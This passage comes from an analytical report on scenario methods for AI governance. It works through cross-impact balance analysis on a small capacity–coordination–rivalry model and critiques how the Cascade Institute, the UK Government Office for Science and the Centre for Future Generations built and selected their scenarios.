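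- **Capacity:** Strong capacity favours an agreement (+1), because governments can keep their promises. Weak capacity favours none (+1).
- **Coordination:** An agreement favours low rivalry (+1). It also favours strong capacity (+1), because governments need regulators to carry it out. The lack of one favours high rivalry (+1).
- **Rivalry:** Low rivalry favours an agreement (+2) and high rivalry favours none (+2). High rivalry also favours weak capacity (+1), on the theory that a government afraid of losing the race regulates lightly.

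Each score has its opposite on the other value, and all other scores are 0.

| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Strong | Weak | Agreement | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity** | – | – | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weak capacity** | – | – | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **None** | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Low rivalry** | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
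| **High rivalry** | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

One possible combination is strong capacity, no agreement and high rivalry. To test capacity, the analyst adds the effects of no agreement (0) and high rivalry (−1) on strong capacity, which gives −1. The effects of the same two states on weak capacity add up to 0 + 1 = +1. The combination fails because weak capacity has the higher sum.

The chosen value and its alternative have opposite scores, so their sums differ only in sign. The chosen value therefore passes whenever its sum is zero or more.

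| Capacity, coordination, rivalry | Capacity sum | Coordination sum | Rivalry sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, agreement, low | 0 + 1 = +1 | 1 + 2 = +3 | +1 | Consistent |
| Strong, agreement, high | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Strong, none, low | 0 | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 | Fails |
| Strong, none, high | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 | +1 | Fails |
| Weak, agreement, low | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 | +1 | Fails |
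| Weak, agreement, high | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 | Fails |
| Weak, none, low | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Weak, none, high | 0 + 1 = +1 | 1 + 2 = +3 | +1 | Consistent |

The two surviving combinations are the ends of the merged axis, where the variables are either all good or all bad. Here the merging follows from the scores rather than being assumed, and a sceptic can dispute particular scores.

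The result is less impressive than it looks, because the bad end was bound to pass once the good end had. Weimer-Jehle proves that if the scores are mirror images of each other, the opposite of every consistent combination is also consistent. The scores above are not quite mirrored, since high rivalry affects capacity and low rivalry does not. But the sums are mirrored, as the table shows when read from both ends towards the middle.

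Cross-consistency assessment would have kept more combinations than CIB. If a group ruled out an agreement under weak capacity or high rivalry, five of the eight combinations would survive: the four without an agreement, and the one that has an agreement, strong capacity and low rivalry. CIB removes three of these five because of tendencies, so a combination that fails is under pressure to change but may still occur. For example, weak capacity, no agreement and low rivalry roughly describes the world of 2012, though it fails on two of its three variables.

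### One contested score

The score for the effect of high rivalry on capacity has the weakest support in the example, because some events of 2025 and 2026 suggest a positive effect and others a negative one.

Only two combinations depend on this score. Both have no agreement and high rivalry, and they differ in capacity.

| Score of high rivalry on strong capacity | Capacity sum in "strong, none, high" | Capacity sum in "weak, none, high" | Consistent combinations |
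|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Two: the good end and "weak, none, high" |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Three: the good end and both of these |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | Two: the good end and "strong, none, high" |

If the analyst reverses the score, a mixed world replaces the one at the bad end of the merged axis. In this mixed world, two governments firmly control their own labs but compete fiercely without an agreement, a combination that a merged axis cannot show.

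Only the sign of this score matters, so a −3 gives the same survivors as a −1. Halving the largest scores in the matrix, the 2s by which rivalry affects coordination, also leaves the survivors unchanged. Experts who debate whether an influence is strong or moderate may therefore be debating a distinction that doesn't affect the result.

The sign also affects what a funder should do. Suppose a foundation pays lawyers to draft a strict national law, and the law passes while rivalry is high and there is no agreement. If the score is −1, the influences in the matrix push the country back towards weak capacity, whereas if it is +1, they support the law and it is likely to last.

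Given the evidence, 0 is the easiest score to defend, but it can mean several things. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) uses it for no influence, for opposing influences that cancel out, and for cases too uncertain to judge. A reader who sees three consistent worlds cannot tell from that count whether the experts thought rivalry had no effect on capacity or were too uncertain to judge.

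Weimer-Jehle describes several ways to handle disagreement among experts, including adding their matrices together and evaluating each matrix separately, then comparing the results. In this example, both methods give the same result. If one expert scores −1 and another scores +1, the sum is 0, which gives three survivors. Evaluated separately, each expert's matrix has two survivors, and the two matrices together have three different ones.

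Both experts could also be right under different conditions. Rivalry may lead governments to deregulate while AI models seem harmless, and to take control once the models can break into banks. When an influence depends on a third variable, the textbook's remedy is to build a separate matrix for each condition. The score here would be −1 in the matrix for harmless models and +1 in the matrix for dangerous ones. Separate matrices could also handle some of the conflicts that arise only when three values are combined, which cross-consistency assessment cannot express, but every added condition means another matrix to fill in.

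### Slight inconsistencies and successive adjustment

The scores are too rough to justify discarding a combination that fails by a single point, so analysts measure how far it fails. For each variable, they subtract the chosen value's sum from the highest sum among the variable's other values. The largest shortfall is the combination's inconsistency, and analysts may accept combinations up to a set limit. Weimer-Jehle makes this limit depend on the number of variables, because each sum in a larger model includes more scores and can accumulate more errors.

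In the governance example, a limit of 1 would change nothing, because the smallest inconsistency is 2. For instance, under high rivalry and no agreement, strong capacity has a sum of −1 and weak capacity has a sum of +1, a difference of 2. A limit of 2 would admit four more combinations, for a total of six out of eight, so the test would rule out very little.

The two combinations that would still fail, each by 6, are a weak government with an agreement amid high rivalry, and strong governments on friendly terms without an agreement. Rejecting the first seems right, but rejecting the second is questionable because friendly governments have no treaty on many subjects. The second combination fails because low rivalry is scored +2 in favour of an agreement, and an analyst who saw this result might well lower that score.

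Analysts can also repair a failed combination step by step, a process Weimer-Jehle calls succession. They change each inconsistent variable to the value with the highest sum, recalculate and repeat. In the example of the five acquaintances, one starting combination needs five rounds to reach a consistent one, because each change of opinion makes somebody else's opinion inconsistent.

A sequence like this looks like a history, and it is tempting to read it as one. In the governance example, the world of about 2012, with weak capacity, no agreement and low rivalry, has two variables to repair. Where it ends up depends on which one changes first:

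- **Rivalry first:** With no agreement, high rivalry has the higher sum. Rivalry rises, and the world settles at the bad end.
- **Coordination first:** With low rivalry, an agreement has the higher sum. The powers sign one, capacity then grows to carry it out, and the world settles at the good end.
- **Both at once:** The powers sign an agreement just as rivalry rises. In the next round the agreement collapses and rivalry falls, which brings back the starting point. The cycle never ends.

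Actual events roughly followed the first path. The scores did not require this, and it would be a mistake to treat the match as a successful prediction.

Weimer-Jehle defines four such rules. The analyst can adjust all inconsistent variables at once, adjust them all by only one step along their scales, adjust only the most inconsistent variable, or work down a list that puts the fastest-changing variable first. All four rules lead to the same consistent combinations, but they differ in the cycles they produce and in the weight of each consistent combination, which is the number of starting combinations that lead to it.

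The choice of adjustment rule can greatly change how many combinations end in a given outcome. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, compared rules on a model of population, income and education with 27 combinations. One combination, high population with low income and low education, was a trap that was consistent under both rules. When they adjusted all the variables at once, only the trap combination itself ended there, while eight combinations ended in a cycle. When they adjusted one variable at a time in a fixed order, six combinations ended in the trap and the cycle disappeared.

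### The Cascade Institute's model of 2040

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied CIB on a much larger scale. Homer-Dixon and colleagues described the world in 2040 with 11 variables, including the economy, energy, conflict, inequality and world order. The variables have 45 values in total, which make 4.05 million combinations. The team entered more than 1,800 scores and found 11 consistent combinations, which they sorted into three groups.

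| Group | Consistent combinations | Combinations that lead there | Smallest lead over the next-best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | About 3.04 million | 0 |
| Mad Max (general collapse) | 1 | About 540,000 | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | About 11,000 | 2 |

The remaining 460,000 or so combinations lead to none of the eleven, presumably because they end in cycles.

In the Hope combination, strong democracies, a rules-based international order, low violence and fast technical progress support each other. Homer-Dixon and colleagues consider its existence very important, and it is encouraging within the model. It passes the test by a wider margin than any other combination, despite its tiny weight.

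The calculation does not support their claim that the consistent combinations are the world's most probable futures. A weight counts every conceivable starting combination equally, including millions that look nothing like the present, whereas the real world starts from only one. The weights also come from adjusting all variables at once, and other adjustment rules might give different weights. Schweizer and colleagues, who also worked with CIB, want readers to treat such results as suggestive rather than predictive.

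The leads are also very small. In all nine versions of Illiberal Decline, at least one variable has an alternative value that ties with the chosen one, so changing a single score by one point could make the combination fail. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. Some will, but each sum adds ten scores. If each score were independently off by about one point, the sum would typically be off by about √10, or roughly 3, which is more than the lead of any of the eleven combinations. The broad picture of many mediocre futures and one good one may be less sensitive to such errors than the individual combinations are.

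Another difficulty is that a 3 means a strong influence in Weimer-Jehle's scheme, but in the Cascade model it means that the team was very confident of the influence. A weak effect that everybody accepts and a strong one that nobody is sure about could get similar scores or opposite ones, depending on how each expert understood the question. Adding up strengths makes sense if influences accumulate, but it is less clear what a sum of confidences measures.

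The model's closest variable to coordination is world order. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an earlier version of the model with ten variables, in which the team called this one global governance and gave it four values, from minimal engagement to "thick global governance". In the 2025 version it has five values. A rules-based order appears only in Hope, and thick global governance in none of the eleven.

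Two versions of Illiberal Decline are exceptions to what otherwise resembles a merged axis, with one good end and many scenarios at the other. They combine a managed rollout of information technology with consolidated blocs and international war. In both, somebody controls the technology while the powers fight, much like the mixed world that appears in the governance example when the contested score changes sign. The team plans to publish the whole matrix with the reasons for its scores, so that critics can enter their own and see which combinations remain.

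### Does CIB favour stable worlds too much?

A combination passes the test when nothing in the model pushes it to change. Schweizer and colleagues acknowledge the objection that many systems keep changing and have no clear "final state". AI governance may well be one of them, since the technology changes faster than most institutions can respond. If so, an analyst who kept only stable combinations could discard the conditions governments will face over the next several years.

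The world of late 2026 shows the problem because it combines high rivalry and no agreement with partial capacity, a value that the small example lacks. The present is consistent if the analyst rounds capacity down to weak, but fails under the original scores if the analyst rounds it up to strong. A planner should not discard a combination that describes the present because of how the analyst rounded one value.

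CIB scores also measure only the strength of influences, not how long a variable takes to change in response. The combination describing the world of about 2012 fails the test, yet the United States did not impose broad restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips until 2022. For a five-year plan made in 2012, that inconsistent combination would have been more useful than either of the consistent ones.

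The defence of CIB is stronger for distant dates, because if unstable combinations tend to break down, fewer should remain after fifteen years than after three. The test therefore suits the Cascade Institute's 2040 horizon better than the many AI scenarios that stop at 2030. But the defence assumes that the influences stay the same, and a new kind of AI model could change them long before the system settles.

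In one of several attempts to add change over time, Schweizer and colleagues replaced the fixed adjustment rules with probabilities, so that a combination can move in several directions and even a consistent one may not last. This method shows the transitions between combinations, but the results depend on the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The combination of low population, high income and high education almost always stayed the same from one step to the next under one formula, but had only a 15% chance of doing so under another. Schweizer and colleagues also warn that adjustment makes sense only for changes that can be undone. A country can repeal an AI law, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are on the internet, so an analyst would have to remove any path that required such a recall.

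Another approach divides the future into periods. In dynamic CIB, which the energy researcher Stefan Vögele and colleagues introduced in 2019, analysts build a new matrix whenever a variable crosses a threshold. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, considers this too laborious because nobody knows in advance how many matrices will be needed. Zhao instead proposes that experts fill in one matrix for each period at the start, pick the consistent combination with the greatest weight in each, and link these combinations into a chain.

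For AI governance, the first matrix might describe the years before models become dangerous and the second the years after. But Zhao notes that when the scores are symmetrical, the best and worst combinations can have equal weight, and the chain may then leap from one to the other between neighbouring periods. This problem occurs in the governance example, where the best and worst combinations have equal weight whether the analyst adjusts everything at once or puts rivalry first. Zhao suggests weighting the combinations by hand or letting experts vote, but this brings back much of the judgement that the calculation was supposed to constrain. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method, lists a project on multi-stage scenarios with disruptions and changes of path, so the group's researchers evidently still consider the matter open.

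For a plan that covers only the next few years, a simpler option is to keep some of the failed combinations and use the sums to describe them. For example, the combination of strong capacity, no agreement and high rivalry fails only on capacity. A scenario writer can use that result to describe a government that has strict rules for its labs and faces constant demands to relax them for the sake of the race. The writer has to explain what keeps the rules in place, such as a statute that courts have upheld or a recent accident that voters remember, and what would happen if that support were lost.

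## How are a few scenarios chosen from those that survive?

Cross-consistency assessment left 22 of the 27 combinations in the governance box, more than most ministers are likely to read. Many are also nearly alike. Nine have no agreement and differ only in capacity and rivalry. The assessment tests whether each combination is consistent, but a useful set also needs scenarios that differ from each other. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists "differentiated" as a requirement for the whole set, separate from the plausibility and consistency of each scenario.

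There are 7,315 ways to pick four combinations out of 22. Planners have several rules for choosing, but Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki find that none is widely established (*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, 2025).

### Taking the most consistent

The simplest rule is to rank the combinations by consistency and take the top few. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, score each pair of values from −3 to +3 and average the scores, so several good pairs can outweigh a bad one. They consider this fairer than discarding an interesting combination because of one pair, but they allow a score of minus infinity for a pair that should rule a combination out.

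The top of such a ranking tends to contain near-copies. In the example of a Finnish electricity company, reduced to three variables, two of the six most consistent combinations differ only in digitalisation. Ranking hardly helps in the governance box, where 16 of the 22 combinations tie for first place because every judged pair in them fits.

### Maximising the differences

Another rule is to choose combinations that are as different from each other as possible. An easy measure of difference is the number of variables on which two combinations have different values. Four combinations make six pairs, so the analyst has to turn six differences into one number for the set. The average is an obvious choice, but it can hide twins, as in this set:

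- partial capacity, no agreement, managed rivalry
- partial capacity, no agreement, open confrontation
- strong capacity, an agreement including both powers, low rivalry
- weak capacity, an agreement among allies, open confrontation

The two combinations with partial capacity differ only in rivalry, yet the average difference between pairs is 2.5 variables, the highest possible for any four combinations from this box. Aalto and colleagues avoid missing such close pairs by using the smallest difference between any two members, which is 1 here. Tietje's *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (2005) uses a harmonic mean, which also penalises close pairs. It compares three selection procedures on one large case and finds that they lead to similar scenarios.

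Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, recommend choosing a set of scenarios that is as diverse as possible, because sets often either stay close to business as usual or mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, measured six well-known sets and found them fairly diverse. They also saw a trade-off, because adding scenarios can cover more possibilities but can also make a set more redundant.

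The number of differences between two worlds also depends on how the analyst drew up the box. If the planner splits domestic capacity into American and Chinese capacity, two worlds that used to differ on one variable may differ on two, although nothing about the worlds has changed. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a diversity measure designed to be robust to this kind of uncertainty and applies it to regional scenarios on food security and environmental change.

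### Two rules that can restore the merged axis

Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that a set of scenarios chosen to differ from one another can leave out some values, including ones the experts thought important. They instead look for the smallest set of combinations that includes every value. If several sets qualify, they take the one whose least consistent member has the highest consistency score.

Three combinations are enough to cover the nine values in the governance box, and 16 sets of three do so. Only two of these sets are made up of combinations in which every judged pair fits. One set has an all-good, an all-middling and an all-bad combination, which is the merged axis with a midpoint. The other differs only in swapping managed rivalry and open confrontation. The scores do not distinguish between the two sets, so an analyst could follow a sensible rule and still publish the axis that the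 box was meant to replace.

The method of Aalto and colleagues produces a few scenarios more directly. They treat each variable as continuous and normally distributed, and ask experts how strongly each pair is correlated. They then place scenarios at opposite ends of the principal components, the directions in which the variables jointly vary most. A component gets its own pair of scenarios only if its variance is large enough relative to the largest component's.

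Suppose all three governance variables have the same positive correlation r, with low rivalry counted as good. The variance is 1 + 2r along the direction from all bad to all good, and 1 − r along each of the other two. Aalto and colleagues suggest one half as a possible cut-off, so the other directions drop out if

(1 − r)/(1 + 2r) < 1/2, which means r > 1/4.

Any correlation above 0.25 therefore leaves two scenarios, all good and all bad, while a correlation of 0.25 or below leaves six. They warn that people usually overestimate correlations and suggest capping them at 0.5, which is too high to change the result here. The method makes sense for a planner who wants to cover the likeliest range of outcomes with very few scenarios, but it is a poor choice for anyone who built a Zwicky box to find the mixed worlds.

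### Clusters, votes and failing policies

An analyst can also sort the combinations into families and write up one member of each. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes a project on Melbourne's stormwater that generated a very large number of possible transitions and clustered them into a few ideal types. Sorting the governance combinations by coordination gives three families, with four, nine and nine members. The analyst still has to choose a member from each, and choosing the most typical one tends to leave out the unusual combinations.

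A different way to form families uses the scores from cross-impact balance analysis. *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) merges consistent combinations if a small disturbance can turn one into another. Its example, with variables for trade, security and economic performance, has 36 combinations, four of them consistent. Allowing disturbances of up to three points merges these four into two, a stagnant nationalist world and a growing one with more open trade. This is a better reason to merge two worlds than a count of shared labels, but the method requires a full matrix of scores and a decision about how large a disturbance to allow.

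In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) compared clustering, scenario matrices and generic archetypes with a computer search for sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. The search did best on those three qualities, which is unsurprising because they designed it to maximise them. They tested it on only one simple model, of residential segregation.

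Often people choose the final scenarios themselves. In 2017, Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps vital goods and services available in a crisis, wanted scenarios for 2030. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report that its ten variables, with four values each, made about a million combinations, and that software kept the 10,000 most consistent. The coverage rule could have reduced these to four. But the client wanted five scenarios, including some values that might not appear in any of the most consistent combinations, so the team picked the final set by hand.

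When people choose scenarios by hand or by vote, they get ones they care about. But Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that workshops can drift towards futures that feel familiar. Their program instead returns one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach. Starting from relations among six countries in January 2021 and allowing up to five events, it produced eight outcomes. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and each matches the ending of one of the scenarios. The researchers designed the program after the wars, so hindsight may have helped.

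Under the remaining rule, the analyst takes a proposed policy, finds the worlds in which it fails, and writes scenarios about those. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines this rule with a diversity rule to choose scenarios for climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins.

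For example, a small country might build no defences against dangerous AI models because it trusts Washington and Beijing to hold them back. That plan fails wherever capacity is weak, as it is in six of the 22 combinations. At most two of those six can be chosen if every pair must differ on two variables. One such pair consists of a scenario with no agreement and open confrontation, and another with an agreement among allies and low rivalry. The second would show the country's ministers that their plan can fail even when the great powers are on good terms. The ministers would also need a scenario in which the plan works, because a set made up only of failures would mislead them about the plan as a whole.

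### Four governance scenarios without a merged axis

Suppose a think tank wants four scenarios for a general audience, any two of which must differ on at least two of the three variables. Of the 7,315 possible sets, 1,102 meet this condition. The think tank also wants both ends of the merged axis, because readers will expect them, and that leaves 38 sets. Finally, it wants sharp contrasts, so it uses only strong or weak capacity, and only low rivalry or open confrontation. Exactly one set remains:

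- **Weak capacity, no agreement, open confrontation.** The two powers have broken off contact or are fighting, and at least one of them cannot control its own labs.
- **Strong capacity, an agreement including both, low rivalry.** Both governments have laws that let them hold back dangerous models, and they have promised each other to use them.
- **Strong capacity, an agreement among allies, open confrontation.** Each government firmly controls its labs, and at least one of them shares binding rules with its friends while confronting the other.
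- **Weak capacity, an agreement among allies, low rivalry.** Chips move freely between the two powers. The United States, say, keeps a binding agreement with Europe, but China cannot make its own developers obey.

A merged axis can represent the all-bad and all-good worlds, but it leaves out the world with strong national control and open hostility and the one with weak control and good relations. A two-by-two matrix also produces four scenarios, so a planner can keep the number small without merging the variables.

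The four scenarios omit partial capacity and managed rivalry, the values that describe late 2026. With the present world added as a fifth scenario, the set would include all nine values. The present world also differs from each of the four on at least two variables. Another weakness is that the scenario with weak capacity and low rivalry contains a strained pair, weak capacity with an agreement among allies. A cautious team could raise capacity to partial in that scenario, and the set would still meet the two-variable condition.

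### Does the judgement come back?

A sceptic can object that the analyst prunes rigorously but then chooses the final scenarios by taste. The example supports this objection, because the two-variable condition still allowed 1,102 sets and the think tank narrowed them to one by adding two preferences of its own. If it had used the coverage rule, it might have published the merged axis.

The usual reply is that the judgement is now visible and anyone can repeat the selection under another rule. In the river-basin study, Carlsen and colleagues added their criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice. Planners typically choose three scenarios, including a positive and a negative extreme. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* (Graessler and Oezcan, 2024) proposes numerical quality measures for this step.

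Disclosing the selection rule only partly guards against bias, because a team could try several rules and report the one that gave the scenarios it already liked. To reduce this risk, the team can choose the rule before it sees which combinations survive and also publish the scenarios a second rule would have selected.

A better reply is that mistakes do less damage at this stage than when the experts exclude pairs, where they can wrongly tell readers that a world cannot happen. A combination they don't select stays on the published list of 22, so a ministry with a different problem can still write it up.

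### Drawing the set as a two-by-two

Readers like a matrix, and the think tank can still give them one. It draws capacity and rivalry as the axes and writes the coordination value inside each box:

| | Low rivalry | Open confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity** | Agreement including both powers | Agreement among allies |
| **Weak capacity** | Agreement among allies | No agreement |

Each scenario gets its own box because two scenarios in the same box could differ only in coordination, which would violate the two-variable condition. The scenarios were chosen before the axes, which only arrange them, although the result looks like an ordinary matrix.

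That makes the drawing easy to misread. Neighbouring boxes differ on one axis, so under the same condition they must also differ in coordination. A reader who moves from low rivalry to open confrontation in the top row might attribute every change in the story to rivalry, even though the agreement between the powers has also disappeared. The four boxes also cover only nine of the 22 combinations. The other 13 involve partial capacity or managed rivalry.

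The Finnish project had a similar problem with its map of the 10,000 combinations. The two dimensions on the page captured only about 31% of the variation, and most of the difference between two of the five final scenarios lay in the part that the map left out. The software compensated by showing all the values of any point a user clicked. On paper, the caption has to do that work. For the governance set it might read:

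*Four of the 22 combinations that passed a consistency check, chosen so that any two differ on at least two of three variables. Coordination changes between neighbouring boxes along with the axis. The scenarios leave out partial capacity and managed rivalry, which describe the world of late 2026. The full list and the selection rule are in the appendix.*

If the think tank adds the present as a fifth scenario, it can place that scenario in the centre of the drawing, since partial capacity and managed rivalry are the middle values of the two axes. It should then explain in the caption that the centre represents only the present scenario, because several other combinations, including one with an agreement between the two powers, would occupy the same spot.

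## How have AI scenario projects used these methods?

Civil servants, think tanks and academic researchers have built AI scenarios from tables of variables. The British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick exercise for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the office updated it in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed experts to fill a far larger table. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used several small tables to collect crises governments should prepare for.

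| Project | Possible combinations | Left after exclusions | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 round | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 210, by the four rules it lists | 5, with ten endings |
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | No count | 4 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 32, in four sets of 8 | No exclusions | 28 or 29 |

### Britain's 2023 scenarios

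The British team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. Each group became an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team then checked each outcome against every outcome on the other axes, 40 pairs in all, and dropped the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and a vote among experts helped the team pick the final five.

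Grouping the uncertainties reduced the number of combinations much more than pruning did. As separate yes/no questions, the 27 uncertainties would have made about 134 million combinations, but the team had reduced these to 32 before anyone judged a pair. The geopolitical axis combined four of the uncertainties: cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and dependence on global supply chains. It ran from countries aligning their rules, with little conflict, to countries moving their rules apart, with more conflict. Because this axis already combined coordination and rivalry when the morphological analysis began, judging pairs could not separate them.

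Of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, two scored 1 out of 5 on global cooperation and two scored 2. The highest score was 3, for "AI Disappoints", in which the technology improves more slowly than expected. The office deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios because it wanted policymakers to have problems to solve and because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need new policies. The low scores therefore do not mean that it found a cooperative world impossible.

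That choice suits a stress test, but it weakens one of the project's findings. The team inferred from the scenarios that any better future would probably include stronger international collaboration. This may well be true, but none of the scenarios describes a highly cooperative world, so readers can't check whether the problems become easier to manage in one.

The experts also recorded which outcomes go together most naturally. They thought safe AI fitted best with high cooperation, since countries can be surer of safety if they agree on the same processes. Tightly controlled access, they thought, fitted with high cooperation too. The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" goes against both judgements because it combines tightly controlled access and top marks for safety with the lowest score for cooperation. The team kept it, which was right if the judgements described tendencies, since a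 few technology companies could build safe systems while their governments quarrel.

### The 2026 update

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science split the axis for use into two, adoption and labour displacement, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The split also made it possible to compare the two variables as a pair. For example, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored 3 for use, but its successor, "Transformation Economy", scores 5 for adoption, because job losses on that scale would require a great many firms to adopt AI.

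The team also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from the access axis to the capability axis because it judged that they correlate more directly with capability. It thus separated one pair of correlated variables and merged another. Six two-ended axes would give 64 combinations and 60 pairs of values, but the method chapter gives pruning counts only for the 2023 round. Four of the five new scenarios are revised versions of old ones. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", was added to balance risks with opportunities. It scores 5 on cooperation, compared with 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the others, although the description of its chart puts it at about 4.

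Coordination and rivalry still share an axis, but the new ends are better than the old ones. At the bottom, rivalry over military AI leads to fragmentation and conflict. At the top, countries agree on shared standards while strategic competition and militarisation continue. This mix resembles November 2026 more than the old picture of general harmony did. The axis omits low rivalry, which is defensible for a 2030 horizon.

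The bottom end of the scale is more of a problem, because "Take-Off" and "Transformation Economy" both score 1 even though a defence ministry would prepare for them quite differently. In "Take-Off", the AI arms race is as tense as the Cold War, and governments act recklessly for fear of falling permanently behind. The account of cooperation in "Transformation Economy" includes no arms race. It describes countries like Britain that depend on a few foreign suppliers and have little leverage in trade talks.

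The top score of 5 can also mislead, because a reader who saw only the number might imagine a working treaty between the US and China. "Augmented Growth" gets a 5, but in that scenario allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners have set shared safety standards, and compliance outside that group is only partial. Under the tests in the governance box, this would count at best as an agreement among allies, which is the middle value.

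None of the axes covers domestic capacity. The scenarios exclude any new British government policy so that departments can test their own plans against them. This is a good reason to leave out British capacity, but not American or Chinese capacity. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and their governments' behaviour is an outside condition for a British planner.

How far governments control AI developers evidently matters in these scenarios, because the stories describe it under "distribution and model access". That axis measures how concentrated and accessible AI is, so its scores do not show the degree of government control. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" describe, in nearly identical words, an American government that steers the leading companies without owning them, but they score 3 and 1 respectively. In "Take-Off", which scores 2, a public-private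 partnership controls the best American systems and China has nationalised its AI sector.

### The Centre for Future Generations' nine variables

The Centre for Future Generations asked nine yes/no questions. Four are mainly technical: whether AI agents are economically useful, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers can reliably align very capable systems with their own goals. Three concern who has the technology: whether the American lead over China is narrow, whether one developer is a clear front-runner, and whether powerful open-weight models are available. The last two are whether US–China rivalry is escalating and whether there is a multilateral safety agreement.

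None of the exclusion rules links rivalry directly to the agreement, and 48 of the 210 surviving combinations have both.

The box has no variable for domestic capacity, but its definition of rivalry includes part of it. Rivalry counts as escalated once both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other, which can include nationalising AI companies. A government that nationalises its AI companies gains a great deal of control over them, but this is recorded only as more rivalry.

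The Centre's researchers judged small groups of values and listed four exclusions:

| Values excluded together | Reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, alignment unsolved | Alignment is less critical if AI is less capable |
| Clear front-runner, narrow American lead, no agreement | They cannot all be true |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | The researchers wanted to focus on misuse |
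| Escalated rivalry, no automated AI research | Governments would not race without rapid gains |

The number of survivors is easy to work out, because the nine variables fall into four groups that no rule connects:

- **Automated research, alignment and rivalry:** If AI research is automated, the other two are free, which gives four possibilities. If it is not, alignment must be solved and rivalry cannot have escalated, which gives one. That makes 5.
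- **Front-runner, American lead and agreement:** One of the eight possibilities is excluded, leaving 7.
- **Open-weight models and guardrails:** One of the four is excluded, leaving 3.
- **Useful agents:** No rule applies, so there are 2.

Multiplying these gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, so the rules shrank the original set of 512 by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers then grouped the 210 into ten narratives, a further reduction by a factor of 21, so most of the reduction came from judgement about which narratives mattered.

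In the grouping stage, the researchers identified world states that the scenario set had to include and asked whether the remaining variables would change the policy implications. One such state was a race in which AI research is automated, the American lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Twelve of the 210 combinations fit that description and have escalated rivalry, but they differ in, for example, whether alignment is solved. The researchers merged such variations into other scenarios unless the variations changed the story.

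The first draft assumed that an escalating race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts then argued that the powers might instead settle into a long, guarded standoff, a distinction that the box lacked. The published arms-race scenario includes both endings. The governance box separates them with the values "managed" and "open confrontation", which a yes/no variable for rivalry could not do.

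### Problems with the four rules

Two of the rules have nothing to do with consistency. The researchers said that they also removed combinations they considered irrelevant, and they called the excluded open-weight worlds plausible. Applying only the second and fourth rules, which concern what could happen, would have left 336 combinations. Removing the other 126 was a decision about what to write about, and it belonged at the selection stage.

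Under the first rule, alignment is solved in every remaining combination where AI research is not automated, although the researchers meant only that the question was less pressing in those cases. A third value, "not relevant", would have avoided this. The first rule and the rivalry rule together also skew the set towards rapid progress. Automated research is present in half of the original combinations but in 168 of the 210 that remain, or 80%.

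The third rule's notation contradicts its written explanation. According to the text, the researchers dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The notation, which the table above follows, drops worlds with inadequate guardrails, where misuse is more likely. Both versions leave the same number of worlds, but they keep opposite ones. The guardrails variable also covers only closed models and biological design tools, so neither version reveals much about the misuse of open-weight models.

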